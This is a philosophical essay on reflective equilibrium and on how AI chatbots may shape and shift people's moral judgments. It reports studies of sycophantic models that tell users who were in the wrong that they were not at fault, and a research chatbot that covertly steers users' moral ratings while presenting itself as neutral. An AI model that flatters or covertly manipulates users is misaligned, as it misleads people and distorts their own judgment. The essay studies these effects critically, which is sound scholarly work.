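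This example is symmetrical by design and exact ties are probably rare in life, but a chatbot could affect the outcome without one. If the daughter instead starts with the view that she needn't pay for her father's care, and her other four judgments stay the same, "children first" becomes the only best outcome. So a chatbot that changed one of her five judgments before she began to reflect could settle which principle she ended up with, even if she took every later step herself.

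### Do different starting points lead to the same place?

Beisbart and colleagues also ran their example from 500 random starting points. In 95% of the runs, the process ended with the best score available from that starting point. In three quarters of those, the theory also implied all of the person's commitments and nothing else, which they call a full reflective equilibrium.

Later simulations with the same model tested whether people who start with different views come to agree. They used seven questions, random logical connections and pairs of random starting points. When each member of a pair could reach only one full equilibrium, the two reached the same one about a quarter of the time (648 of 2,444 pairs). Reflection raised the share of pairs with compatible commitments from 7% to 31%, but 17% of the pairs that began compatible ended up incompatible.

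Critics sometimes say that reflective equilibrium can support any position, and the simulations partly rebut this. For a typical set of logical connections, about 870 starting points led to a full equilibrium, but only to about 22 different ones. The demand for simple theories seems to explain much of this narrowing, because few theories are both simple and informative. However, in simulations that tried every possible starting point, each question was answered yes in some full equilibrium and no in another, so the method rules out most combinations of answers but no answer to any single question.

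These figures come from tiny artificial problems and depend on the settings. *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium* compared four versions of the model and found that none performed best in general and that full equilibria were fairly rare in all of them. The simulations are better evidence of what the method permits than of how often real people would diverge.

*Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) presents a different model, in which people meet cases one at a time. A rule consists of a central case and a tolerance for how far other cases can differ from it. For example, the central case might be that a daughter should visit her father when he is ill, he has asked her to come, she lives nearby and she can afford the trip. The tolerance might allow one of these conditions to be false. If she has the intuition that she should visit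 when only two are true, she can change the central case, loosen the tolerance, suppress the intuition, or put the case off until later.

In groups of ten simulated people who started with different rules, members reached nearly ten different equilibria on average. Members could diverge even if they started with the same rule, shared the same intuitions and considered the cases in the same order, because they resolved conflicts differently. Having more intuitions increased the divergence, since each one was another chance to choose differently. Groups came close to full agreement only when their members shared almost everything, including how they resolved conflicts.

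If careful people diverge so easily on their own, the unanimity on East Island needs explaining. Baumgaertner and Lassiter's simulated people never talk to each other. The researchers suspect, but didn't test, that interaction would produce agreement much faster and that a few influential members could greatly reduce the number of equilibria. They mention a teacher who tells students which analysis of a thought experiment most philosophers accept. A chatbot that everyone consults could be far more influential than any teacher. The islanders' agreement would then prove little, like agreement among witnesses who had copied the same story.

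### Three commitments at a time

A society can also end up far from where it started without ever making a large change. Suppose people hold 100 commitments, and three of them change in each round of adjustment between people and their AI systems. Each round keeps 97 of the 100, but if no commitment changes twice, 60 will have changed after 20 rounds.

Assuming that nothing changes back makes a big difference. If three commitments chosen at random flipped in each round, some would flip back, and only about 35 would differ after 20 rounds. A steady push in one direction, such as from a chatbot that always leans toward the adult child, would likely produce drift without reversals.

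The formula for faithfulness shows what could limit such drift. The table applies the formula to the 100 commitments, comparing each position first with the original and then with the position one round earlier.

| Round | Commitments changed since the start | Faithfulness to the start | Faithfulness to the previous round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.9991 | 0.9991 |
| 5 | 15 | 0.9775 | 0.9991 |
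| 10 | 30 | 0.91 | 0.9991 |
| 20 | 60 | 0.64 | 0.9991 |

Beisbart and colleagues always measure faithfulness against the original commitments. Because their formula squares the share of commitments changed, each further change lowers faithfulness more than the one before. Moving from 57 changes to 60 lowers it by about 0.035, which is 39 times as much as the first three changes do. If people instead reset the starting point after every three changes, the twentieth set of three lowers faithfulness only as much as the first, so faithfulness no longer restrains the drift.

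Resetting also makes the result look better than it is. West Islanders who began with the daughter's five judgments and reached "parents first" would score about 0.992. If they then forgot their original judgments and treated their new ones as the starting point, they would score a perfect 1. East Islanders could do the same with "children first".

People can reset the starting point without doing anything unreasonable. A developer may compare each model only with the previous release, and a user may forget what they used to think. A child born in round 15 has no earlier commitments to be faithful to. The arithmetic is the same whether a round lasts a month or a generation, although people are more likely to catch mistakes if it lasts a generation.

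Developers and researchers could resist this drift by recording what people judge now, and why, and comparing later judgments with that record as well as with the previous year's judgments. Even then, faithfulness to earlier judgments is only a mild restraint unless people give it much more weight. At a weight of 0.1, all 60 changes together lower the total score by only 0.036, which a simpler theory could easily offset.

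There are also good reasons not to give it much more weight. Someone who recorded the moral views of a slave-owning society in 1800 would have wanted its later views to differ from the record. The drift calculation measures how far people's views have moved, but on its own it can't distinguish corruption from moral progress.

### Tracing where the islands parted

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon thinks that people who reach different equilibria should look for where they diverged. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of his view, they should ask whether they began with different considered judgments, later adjusted them differently, or considered different principles. At each point where they diverged, they should ask whether they made the better decision or should now change their minds. Scanlon adds that I can accept that someone searched carefully for an equilibrium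 without accepting that they are justified in believing what they found. So the mere existence of West Island doesn't commit East Islanders to relativism.

This could uncover a lot. East Islanders might find that their chatbots had never presented the best arguments for a duty to parents, or had exaggerated how much old people like to be left alone. It would work less well if both islands knew the same facts and arguments but weighed them differently. Each island would then assess the old decisions using judgments those decisions had helped form, and would probably approve of its own decisions.

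Drift is also hard to assess because there may have been no decision to examine. If a view changed slowly over hundreds of conversations, nobody may be able to say why it changed. But if nobody can find a reason for the change, then or now, it is a good candidate for reversal.

Scanlon's method also depends on disagreement. If both islands bought their chatbots from the same company, they might agree about everything and never think to check whether their values were mistaken.

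Suppose the islanders compare their histories and find no fault in either. Scanlon would call this pluralism. On his view, judging two conflicting positions equally justified is no less objective than judging one better justified. Pluralism seems right for many questions about family life. Decent societies can plausibly divide the care of old people differently.

Pluralism is less comfortable for the daughter, who has to take the job or turn it down, and it would be much less acceptable if the islands disagreed about whether parents may beat their children. It also requires that people reached both views well, since otherwise the views are not equally justified. Someone who suspects that AI distorted the views doubts that this requirement is met. An islander who uses pluralism to avoid examining their own island's history is assuming that the history was sound.

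The same problem can arise within one life. David Copp objected that reflective equilibrium is a drifting standard, since a person may reach a new equilibrium even though the relevant facts are the same. Defenders reply that a belief can become better justified as it fits with more of what a person has thought through, even if the moral facts never change. This fairly describes someone who learns from experience, but it would equally describe the 60 changes if each new commitment fitted in well, so the reply doesn't help us tell which kind of drift has taken place.

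### What should people hold fixed?

Catherine Elgin argues that a person's initially tenable commitments have a presumption in their favour, so people need a reason to give them up. Without this requirement, they could achieve coherence by ignoring whatever didn't fit. Baumberger and Brun build on Elgin's account in *Reflective Equilibrium and Understanding* and likewise argue that reflective equilibrium takes more than a coherent position.

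Applied to AI, this puts the burden of proof on those who defend a change in values. If West Islanders used to think that a daughter may take a job abroad and no longer do, they should be able to say what was wrong with the earlier view. It isn't enough to say that their present outlook is more coherent. A change produced only by repetition would fail this test, however well the new view fits with the rest of their outlook.

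Michael DePaul objects to giving initial judgments any priority. He thinks the method should allow for someone to read Marx or Nietzsche and become convinced of a whole new moral outlook. Elgin's view is less strict than this objection suggests, because she accepts that ideas with no initial standing sometimes displace ones that had it. The two disagree mostly about whether the person who wants to keep an initial judgment or the person who wants to drop it has to give a reason. For a society that suspects its AI systems of shifting its values, Elgin's view seems safer, at least for people who can remember or look up what they used to think. It helps the child born in round 15 much less, because AI systems have already influenced that child's earliest commitments.

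Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath raised a more basic problem in "Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?" (2010). They consider a calm, well-informed person who confidently judges that killing at random is morally required. On the standard account, this counts as a considered judgment, so the person might follow the method perfectly and end up with a coherent defence of murder. Kelly and McGrath conclude that people should start from all and only the judgments they are justified in holding. If so, much of the justification for the result comes from the starting judgments rather than the method.

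This argument is about the quality of one equilibrium, so it would apply even if every society had reached the same equilibrium. It also best fits the fear about AI. Islanders could reason without error and still be mistaken because their chatbots had supplied the judgments they reasoned from.

Defenders of reflective equilibrium answer that sorting the justified judgments from the rest in advance requires moral and epistemic standards, which also need examining. The encyclopedia compares the murderous moralist to a scientist determined never to give up creationism. If that scientist follows the usual procedures and reaches absurd conclusions, we blame the fixed belief, not the procedures. This reply covers someone who refuses to revise a belief, but not islanders who would gladly revise theirs and never meet anything that conflicts with them.

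Requiring justified starting points wouldn't guarantee agreement either. In Baumgaertner and Lassiter's simulations, people who shared a rule and all their intuitions could still end up disagreeing. So Kelly and McGrath's requirement would exclude some bad equilibria, but more than one could remain.

### What "mistaken" means

Whether the islanders could be mistaken also depends on what moral truth is. Moral realists think that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone believes. For a realist, both islands could be wrong about the daughter, however much people agreed. Some realists, such as David Brink, hold that reflective equilibrium can provide evidence of moral truth. The islands cast doubt on this view, because if reflection leads similar populations to each of two contradictory answers about equally often, it can't be right more than about half the time on those questions.

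A realist can accept this and conclude that the method, like most methods, is fallible. But Baumgaertner and Lassiter note that the philosopher Michael Smith seems to think moral realism is true only if rational people would converge. On that view, if the islanders were fully rational and still never converged, that would suggest there was no fact for them to find.

Constructivists think that moral truth depends on what people would accept through a suitable process of reasoning. On this view, a society can be mistaken only if it failed to complete that process properly, for instance because its chatbots withheld arguments or flattered people out of their doubts. This makes the objection easier to investigate, since people can look for manipulation without first knowing what children owe their parents. But they have to decide which influences spoil the process, and AI may have shaped their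 views on that as well. If both islands reasoned properly and still disagreed, a constructivist would have to accept that neither was mistaken, or add conditions to the process.

For a relativist, a moral claim is true or false only relative to the standards of some society. East and West Islanders can then both be right by their own standards, and the alternative systems objection loses much of its force. Drift is a harder problem because a drifting society has more than one set of standards. If people in round 20 disagree with people in the first year on 60 points, each group is wrong on those points by the other's standards. A relativist who judges each period by its own standards can't call the drift as a whole a mistake. They can still criticise it while it is happening if the society's current standards condemn changing people's values without their knowledge, but they lose that ground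 for criticism once people no longer object to such changes.

Realists, constructivists and relativists can agree that it is an error to hold a value largely because of a false factual belief. Suppose West Islanders put parents first largely because their chatbots keep telling them, falsely, that most old people are desperately lonely. If they found out, many of the islanders would call their view mistaken by their own standards. They can look for such false beliefs without settling what makes a moral claim true.

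## Do moral intuitions shaped by AI still count as considered judgments?

People who reason carefully from bad starting judgments can end up with a coherent defence of a mistake, so it matters which judgments they start from. Rawls wanted them to start from considered judgments, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out his conditions for these. The person must be able to judge rightly, for example by being reasonably well informed. They must have the opportunity to do so, which they lack if they are frightened or upset. And they must want to judge rightly, which is doubtful if they stand to gain or lose from the answer.

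Suppose a man who has used a chatbot for a year hears that a colleague wants to take a job abroad, although her father is frail. He judges that she is free to go. He knows the facts, is calm, and gains nothing either way, so his judgment meets all of Rawls's conditions for a considered judgment, even if he would have judged the opposite a year ago. The conditions apply to his state when he judges, but the chatbot influenced him earlier. They also guard only against his own self-interest, so his judgment would meet them even if the chatbot's developer made money by giving this kind of advice.

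Rawls also proposed discarding judgments that people make with hesitation. Critics of this confidence constraint think it excludes too many judgments. In a 2017 chapter on the method, Knight imagines someone who firmly believes that the state should protect citizens from terrorism, but believes less firmly in privacy, public trials and limits on detention. If this person discards the less firm judgments, the remaining conviction can override almost any civil right.

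The confidence constraint could do even more harm with AI. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Afterwards, those who had talked to a flattering chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right, on a seven-point scale, than those who had talked to one that didn't flatter them. If chatbots make people surer of themselves, the constraint will admit the judgments that a chatbot has strengthened and exclude the older doubts that might have corrected them.

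Kelly and McGrath would also require each judgment to be justified before it enters the process. A weaker requirement excludes only judgments that are inconsistent or rest on factual errors, and the man's judgment could easily meet it. Knight rejects both requirements and points out that it is hard to cite evidence even for the judgment that no fellow citizen should starve when it can be avoided.

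Whether the man meets Kelly and McGrath's requirement depends on what justification requires. If he only needs to be able to give reasons, the chatbot has given him plenty. If his judgment must also come from a reliable source, he may fail to meet the requirement, but he couldn't discover that by examining the judgment itself.

### Credence and credibility

In 1979, the philosopher Richard Brandt raised the basic objection that there is no reason to think differences in people's initial confidence in their moral judgments match differences in how credible those judgments are. If they don't, reflection may just produce a coherent fiction. Cloos (2009), in *The evidential weight of considered moral judgments*, points out that Brandt's objection requires only that starting points have some evidential weight, not that they be infallible.

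Scanlon's defence is that much of the justification comes from the process of examining and possibly revising one's judgments. That is true, but the probability results about witnesses suggest that fitting judgments together can't create credibility if none of them had any to begin with.

Kauppinen and Hirvelä (2022), in *Reflective Equilibrium*, therefore accept Brandt's demand and argue that considered judgments can often meet it. If people are less prone to error when they are calm, informed and disinterested, the judgments they form in that state have some credibility. But this depends on how reliable people actually are. The man with the colleague, for example, could have unreliable starting points, believe they are sound, and so lack justification without knowing it.

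### Does it matter where a judgment came from?

A debunking argument is an attempt to undermine a belief by explaining what caused it. If the cause would have produced the belief whether or not it was true, then holding the belief is no evidence that it is true. Peter Singer argues this way about the trolley problem. Evolution may explain why people recoil from pushing a man off a bridge, but Singer sees no moral significance in whether a way of killing was possible a million years ago.

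In 2006, Sharon Street argued more generally that natural selection favoured whatever moral attitudes helped our ancestors to reproduce. If moral truths exist independently of what anyone thinks, a match between them and those attitudes would be a remarkable coincidence. Street concluded that there are no such independent truths, not that we know nothing about morality.

David Enoch replies that survival is good and pain is bad, so evolution has pushed people in roughly the right direction on at least some questions. His reply relies on moral judgments, but so does Singer's claim that a cause is morally irrelevant. Kauppinen and Hirvelä conclude that nobody can assess the causes of some moral beliefs without relying on other moral beliefs.

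Training a chatbot on ratings is also a kind of selection. It favours whatever raters approve of, as evolution favoured whatever helped people to reproduce, and neither process selects directly for moral truth. A defender could adapt Enoch's reply and say that people usually approve of good advice. That claim is fairly easy to test, unlike claims about our distant ancestors.

Cheng and colleagues gave 11 AI models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. In every case, other users had voted that the poster was in the wrong. On average, the models told the poster that they were not at fault in 51% of cases. In the experiments, people rated flattering answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted the flattering model more, and were more willing to use it again. Reddit votes don't settle who was at fault, but these results suggest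 that users' approval of an answer is a poor guide to whether it is good advice when the user is at fault.

The usual reply to debunking arguments is that outside influences shape every moral judgment. Parents, schools and religions shaped people's values long before AI did. If such influence were enough to discredit a judgment, hardly any would be left, and critics of AI would have no basis for criticising it. This defeats the simple argument that a judgment is worthless because AI helped to form it.

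It doesn't show that AI-shaped judgments are sound, because upbringing discredits some judgments too. A woman who looks down on a neighbouring people, and realises that she does so only because she grew up hearing jokes about them, has good reason to reconsider. She should ask whether she would hold the view even if it were false, and the man should ask the same about his view of his colleague.

### Experiments on moral advice

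Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl ran the best-known early experiment, reported in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023). In December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, they repeatedly asked it whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. It argued for the sacrifice in some conversations and against it in others. They then showed each of 1,851 people one of its answers and asked them to judge a trolley case. They told some people that the answer came from ChatGPT and others only that it came from a moral advisor. The analysis covers the 767 people who later correctly identified both the advisor and the advice.

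In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) repeated the bridge case with 1,269 people and removed the argument from half of ChatGPT's answers. The table shows how many people in the two experiments thought it right to push the man.

| Advice | Told to push | Told not to push |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment: ChatGPT, with argument | 63% | 25% |
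| First experiment: moral advisor, with argument | 72% | 17% |
| Second experiment: ChatGPT, with argument | 70% | 27% |
| Second experiment: ChatGPT, without argument | 77% | 23% |
| Second experiment: moral advisor, with argument | 75% | 18% |
| Second experiment: moral advisor, without argument | 78% | 19% |

By 2025 ChatGPT no longer took sides on the trolley problem, so these figures no longer describe the model's behavior. They are still useful evidence about people, who followed advice they knew came from a chatbot almost as readily as advice from a supposed expert.

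In the first experiment, 80% of participants said they would have judged the same way without the advice. This is limited evidence that they missed its influence, because advice can move approval from 25% to 63% by swaying only about 19% of the people who read it. The judgments people said they would have made on their own are stronger evidence. If they had been able to correct for the advice, those hypothetical judgments would have been much the same whichever advice they had read. Among people advised by ChatGPT, the hypothetical judgments differed with the advice about as much as the real ones did.

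Newer experiments use live conversations and test people again later. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, built one chatbot that reasons from moral rules and another that reasons from consequences. In their study, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone, discussed them with one of the chatbots a week later, and judged them alone again two weeks after that. Right after the discussions, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in how much they favoured rules and by 0.98 in how much they favoured good outcomes. Two weeks later, the gaps were still 0.53 and 0.73.

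Because the dilemmas were the same each time, some people may have remembered their answers. A second experiment with 274 people looked for effects on new questions. The rule-based chatbot made people favour rules more, which was associated with less support for new policies such as mandatory vaccination and compulsory organ donation. This link is indirect, because a statistical model traces the effect through people's moral leanings. The other chatbot had no such effect on policy views.

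The small experiment in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* also found that shifts in moral judgment lasted two weeks. When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average immorality rating for an act fell from 7.5 to 7.0 on a nine-point scale. Two weeks later it was 6.8, a further drop too small to distinguish from chance. Participants found the persuasive chatbot no less likeable or convincing than a neutral one. The paper infers from this that they were unaware of the influence, but people can notice that someone is persuading them and still like that person. Those who became more lenient about an act did not reliably want less punishment for it. Someone who reflected on both judgments might notice the mismatch and wonder what had changed their mind.

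AI advice doesn't always change what people do. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of it they would give to a malaria charity if they won. On average, people pledged £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT-5.5, £28.30 after talking to another participant, and £30.40 with no advice. These differences were not statistically significant, though the AI could still have made people a few pounds less generous.

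This chatbot had no instructions to persuade, and it affirmed people's plans in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. When the researchers asked the model directly how to split the money, it gave everything to charity all 20 times. But in conversation, the amounts it suggested averaged about £37, almost the same as the human advisers' suggestions. A judgment that comes out of such a conversation is still largely the user's own, but the user may mistake it for one that somebody else has checked.

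### Argument, framing, repetition and deference

Whether influence undermines a judgment depends on how it worked. Suppose the chatbot persuaded the man by argument, pointing out that many frail people would rather have paid carers than a resentful child. He can check whether this is true and whether it applies to his colleague's father. If both are true, the point supports his judgment no matter who mentioned it. It gives much less support if the chatbot left out equally good arguments on the other side. In the experiments by Krügel and colleagues, people moved toward whichever argument they read, which suggests they weren't weighing it against the alternative.

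**Framing** changes how the facts are presented but not the facts themselves. If the man's judgment flips with the wording, it loses support by his own standards, since he doesn't think wording affects what his colleague is permitted to do. Careful thought may not prevent this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a study in which professional philosophers were prone to framing and order effects, and neither reflection nor expertise reduced them. Omission can work like framing. The flattering chatbot in the study by Cheng and colleagues was less likely to mention the other person in a dispute or to consider their point of view.

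**Repetition** mainly makes a person's confidence in a judgment less reliable. Someone who has read the same advice 50 times from the same chatbot has little more reason to believe it than after the first time, though they may feel much surer. They could keep the judgment but with less confidence. Most experiments on moral advice involve a single session, so we don't know how strong this effect is.

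People may also simply defer to AI. In the second experiment by Krügel and colleagues, bare advice influenced people as much as advice with reasons, and they suggest that people welcome any way out of an unpleasant dilemma. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, found that reasons mattered. Some of their 165 participants judged moral dilemmas alone. The rest first heard answers that went against common moral opinion, either from a supposed AI system or from a unanimous group of actors. The AI's bare answers had less influence than its answers with a sentence or two of reasoning, which swayed people about as much as the group. Perhaps the results differ because people need reasons only when the advice strikes them as wrong.

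Participants apparently went along with the group to avoid standing out, but accepted what the AI told them. Over half of what they said aloud in front of the group contradicted what they wrote privately, compared with under 3% for the AI that gave reasons.

*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett) argues that being convinced by an AI system's reasons can help users grow morally, while deferring to it can hold them back. Deference can still be sensible if the adviser is reliable. But ChatGPT in 2022 gave opposite answers to the same question, so deferring to it was no more reliable than tossing a coin.

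### Is AI different from a parent?

AI differs from older influences partly in its reach. A child of strict parents meets children of lenient ones and finds out that people disagree. If hundreds of millions of people consult the same few models, their judgments may shift in the same direction, and their agreement should then count for less as evidence because their judgments aren't independent. This makes a mistake harder to discover, though it doesn't make any one person's judgment less likely to be right.

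People **don't notice the influence**, but this is less distinctive of AI, since few of us could say how our parents shaped our views. Making people aware of the influence may not protect them much. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 2,610 people who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering chatbot. Some saw a banner throughout, warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. They trusted it less than people who saw no banner, but they felt about as sure that they were in the right and were no more willing to make amends. The results don't rule out a small benefit from the warning.

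I think the developer's commercial interest is the most important difference. Newspapers and churches have interests too, but a company that trains its chatbot on users' approval has a reason to let it tell each user what they want to hear. We can therefore predict the direction of the error, and people should be most suspicious of AI-shaped judgments that suit them. The man gains nothing from his view of his colleague, but she would have more reason to doubt the same view if she had got it from the chatbot while deciding whether to go.

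### Exclude, discount or admit?

One policy is to exclude AI-shaped judgments from the start. This would keep out the errors people picked up from chatbots, but also whatever they learned from chatbots' good arguments. It also conflicts with reflective equilibrium as Scanlon understands it, which doesn't allow people to exclude any class of considered judgments in advance. And someone who has used chatbots since childhood might have very few judgments left.

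People also need to know which judgments to exclude, and the work of Krügel and colleagues suggests that they can't tell by introspection. A written record of the man's earlier views would show which ones had changed, though not whether the chatbot had changed them. Experiments can establish the cause, but only for groups. A developer could randomly assign people to read opposite advice on a question, and exclude judgments on that question if the two groups' answers differed too much.

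Another policy is to admit AI-shaped judgments but give them less weight. The first trolley experiment shows how someone might calculate the reduction. If nobody rejects advice just to be contrary, then 25% of people approve of pushing and 37% disapprove whatever ChatGPT tells them, while 38% go along with its advice. Among the 63% who approved after ChatGPT told them to push, about three in five would have disapproved after the opposite advice, so their approval should count for much less. No individual can tell which group they belong to, but researchers can see that the people with stable views oppose pushing by 37 to 25.

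Discounting needs an experiment for every question. More seriously, if AI has shaped all of someone's judgments about parents, halving the weight of each leaves their relative weights unchanged. Discounting also doesn't correct a consistent bias, just as trusting a bathroom scale less doesn't correct a reading that is always two kilos too heavy.

The last policy is to **admit every judgment** and use wide reflective equilibrium to work out which to keep. Most defenders of the method would favour this. The evidence about AI influence would count as a background theory, just as Singer's evolutionary account can, and people could revise their judgments in light of it. They wouldn't have to assess each judgment before admitting it.

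But the policy protects only people who know about the influence and can act on what they know. Kauppinen and Hirvelä concede that the method lets naive people go on relying on distorted judgments, and the warning labels had little effect even on people who had read them. A banner is a much weaker prompt than sustained reflection, so the labels' weak effect doesn't refute the policy. The policy also works only if people have enough sound judgments to expose the bad ones. The philosopher Yuri Cath argues that one or two terrible judgments won't survive reflection, and that people reach terrible conclusions only if many of their starting beliefs are bad. So the policy should work reasonably well if AI has affected a few of the man's views, and badly if it has affected most of them.

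I would count AI-shaped judgments as considered by default, since the alternatives require knowledge that people mostly don't have. But I would exclude a judgment if experiments show that most people who make it would have said the opposite after opposite advice. I would make an exception if the person can defend it with reasons that hold up once they have also heard the best case against it. The man could test his own judgment by asking the chatbot to make the best case that his colleague should stay, and by putting the question to someone who has looked after a frail parent. If he changes his mind each time, he doesn't yet have a considered judgment about her, however calm and well informed he is.

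## Who decides which commitment gives way when AI exposes an inconsistency?

Anyone who admits all their considered judgments will find that some of them conflict. AI systems can be good at finding such conflicts, since they can compare what someone says today with what they said last month. Suppose a woman tells a chatbot, in separate conversations, that she believes three things:

1. Causing serious suffering for a minor benefit is wrong.
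2. Factory farming causes serious suffering for a minor benefit.
3. Factory farming is not wrong.

Philosophers call this an inconsistent triad because any two of the claims can be true together, but all three can't. To be consistent, she has to give up at least one of them, but logic doesn't determine which one.

| What she gives up | How she might defend it | What else she may have to rethink |
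|---|---|---|
| The principle (1) | Only human suffering counts | Her objections to dogfighting and to testing cosmetics on rabbits |
| The factual claim (2) | Cheap meat is a major benefit to poor families | Her views on diet and household budgets |
| The verdict (3) | She had never thought about it properly | Her shopping, and her opinion of her brother, who runs a poultry farm |

One chatbot might suggest that she reconsider factory farming, another that her principle is too broad, and a third that cheap food matters more than she thinks. These suggestions would lead her to different moral outlooks, yet fact-checkers could pass all three because none needs to contain a logical error or a falsehood. Logic doesn't settle which commitment she should revise, so whoever proposes the revision influences her choice.

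### Rules for choosing what to revise

The philosopher Quine offered a rule that seems to remove this influence. In 1951 he wrote that people can hold on to any statement, whatever happens, if they change their other beliefs drastically enough. He added that they tend to disturb the whole system of beliefs as little as possible, and later called this the maxim of minimum mutilation.

To follow the maxim, the woman needs a way to measure disturbance, which the maxim doesn't specify. Suppose eight of her other beliefs depend on the principle, two on the verdict and one on the factual claim. If she counts beliefs, she should drop the factual claim. But she would then be deciding how much animals suffer, or how much people gain, by what is convenient to believe. Quine would resist this where observation bears on the claim, but observation alone can't settle whether a benefit is minor. If she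 instead measures how much her life would have to change, giving up the verdict would probably be the most disruptive, because of her brother.

Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published the standard formal theory of belief revision in 1985. Alchourrón and Makinson had come to the subject by asking what remains of a legal code when a legislature repeals something that its other provisions imply. In their theory, a person who revises their beliefs always accepts the new claim and then gives up enough old ones to restore consistency.

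What the woman has to give up therefore depends on which claim counts as new. If the chatbot presents "factory farming is wrong" as the new claim, she has to give up her verdict and can keep the other two beliefs. If it first gets her to reaffirm that factory farming is not wrong, and treats that as the new claim, she has to give up the principle or the factual claim. Later theorists developed versions in which a person may reject the new claim but then needs a reason to prefer the old ones.

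To choose between the principle and the factual claim, the theory uses an *entrenchment ordering*, which ranks beliefs by how reluctant the person is to give them up. Gärdenfors and Makinson set out its rules in 1988. If A implies B, then B must be at least as entrenched as A, because nobody can consistently give up B and keep A. It also follows from the rules that

entrenchment of "A and B" = the lower of the entrenchments of A and B

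When the woman has to give up "A and B", she keeps A only if it is more entrenched than the pair, and likewise for B. So if she ranks the principle above the factual claim, she gives up the factual claim. If she ranks them equally, she gives up both. The rules permit either ranking, or a tie, so she must already have a ranking before she can apply them.

Rawls left this decision to people's convictions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he treated some, such as opposition to religious intolerance, as "provisional fixed points", which a theory should normally fit but which people may still revise. The woman could treat her principle as a fixed point and her brother could just as sincerely treat the verdict as one, but Rawls's method gives no way to tell in advance which of them has chosen well.

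Few people have already ranked all their moral beliefs. If they work out a ranking only after someone shows them a conflict, how that person presents the conflict may affect the ranking.

### What people see first

The best evidence for this comes from philosophers. In *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) gave moral puzzles to 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone judged two versions of the trolley problem in random order. One was Switch, the usual case in which someone diverts the trolley. In the other, someone either pushes a person into the trolley's path or drops them there through a trapdoor.

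People rated Switch 3.2 on average if they saw it first and 4.2 if they saw it second, on a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). Ratings of pushing changed much less, from 5.5 when it came first to 5.2 when it came second. Of those who saw Switch first, 24% gave pushing and switching the same rating, compared with 45% of those who saw pushing first. The order affected philosophers no less than the others. Among professors who specialised in ethics, 26% rated the two cases alike if they saw Switch first and 56% did if they saw it second.

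Someone who approves of switching and objects to pushing has to explain the difference or change one of the judgments. The results suggest that the order of the cases affects which they do, and that the less firmly held judgment tends to shift toward the firmer one. A chatbot could try to get the woman to change her verdict by asking about a dog that spends its life in a cage before asking about hens, or to keep it by starting with a family that can barely afford food. Nobody has tested this on the triad.

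Wording mattered even more. In one puzzle, a disease will kill 800 people unless officials act. They can save 200 for certain, or take a one-in-four chance of saving everyone. In the first such puzzle they saw, 79% of philosophers chose the gamble when the options described how many people would die, compared with 32% when the options described how many would be saved. Some psychologists think it can be rational to respond to the wording, because readers may take "200 will be saved" to mean "at least 200". Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then have had the same effect on the second puzzle, but it didn't.

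Reflection didn't reduce these effects, even though half the participants were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and took about twice as long as the rest. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* reports that later work has confirmed the findings about philosophers. Rawls had in mind a far more sustained process than a minute or two of thought, and that process might reduce the effects.

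The evidence that order changes people's *principles* is weaker. In an earlier study by the same pair, the order of the cases shifted philosophers' support for the doctrine of double effect, which holds that killing someone as a means is worse than killing them as a side effect. Support was 62% after one order and 46% after the other. In the larger study the figures were 59% and 62%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Perhaps principles are harder to change than verdicts. If so, a chatbot trying to steer the woman would have more success changing her view of factory farming than her principle.

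AI systems have the same weakness. Van Nuenen (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, collected 129,156 judgments of everyday disputes from four models. In 37.9% of the disputes, the verdict stayed the same after superficial changes to the text but flipped when the story was told from another point of view. PsyPost reported on research finding that language models favour inaction and answer "no" more often than "yes". A model with that bias could answer "no" both when the woman asks whether factory farming is wrong and when she asks whether it is acceptable.

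### Tools that look for contradictions

Several researchers want AI to expose inconsistencies and leave the repair to the user. In *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement When We Could have a Socrates?*, Lara (2021) argues that AI can improve people morally only by making them better at deciding for themselves. The proposed assistant would use dialogue and stay neutral. One of the people who developed the idea told Nautilus that the assistant would help users consider facts and think more coherently without telling them what is right.

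*Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?* (2025) proposes a more personal adviser that confronts users with gaps between the values they state, the values they aspire to and how they behave. To guard against "value hijacking", the paper would have the user take part in both the deliberation and the decision.

Taking part isn't much protection if the adviser has a hidden aim. In the experiment reported in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, the researchers told the chatbot to act as an empathetic ethics coach "with neutral position", but also to raise a person's immorality rating if it was below the midpoint of the scale, lower it if it was above, and never state which way it was pushing. To raise a rating, the chatbot was to use questions and comparisons to bring up harms or alternatives the person had neglected, without judging the person, an approach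 that would look to the user very much like the Socratic assistant's.

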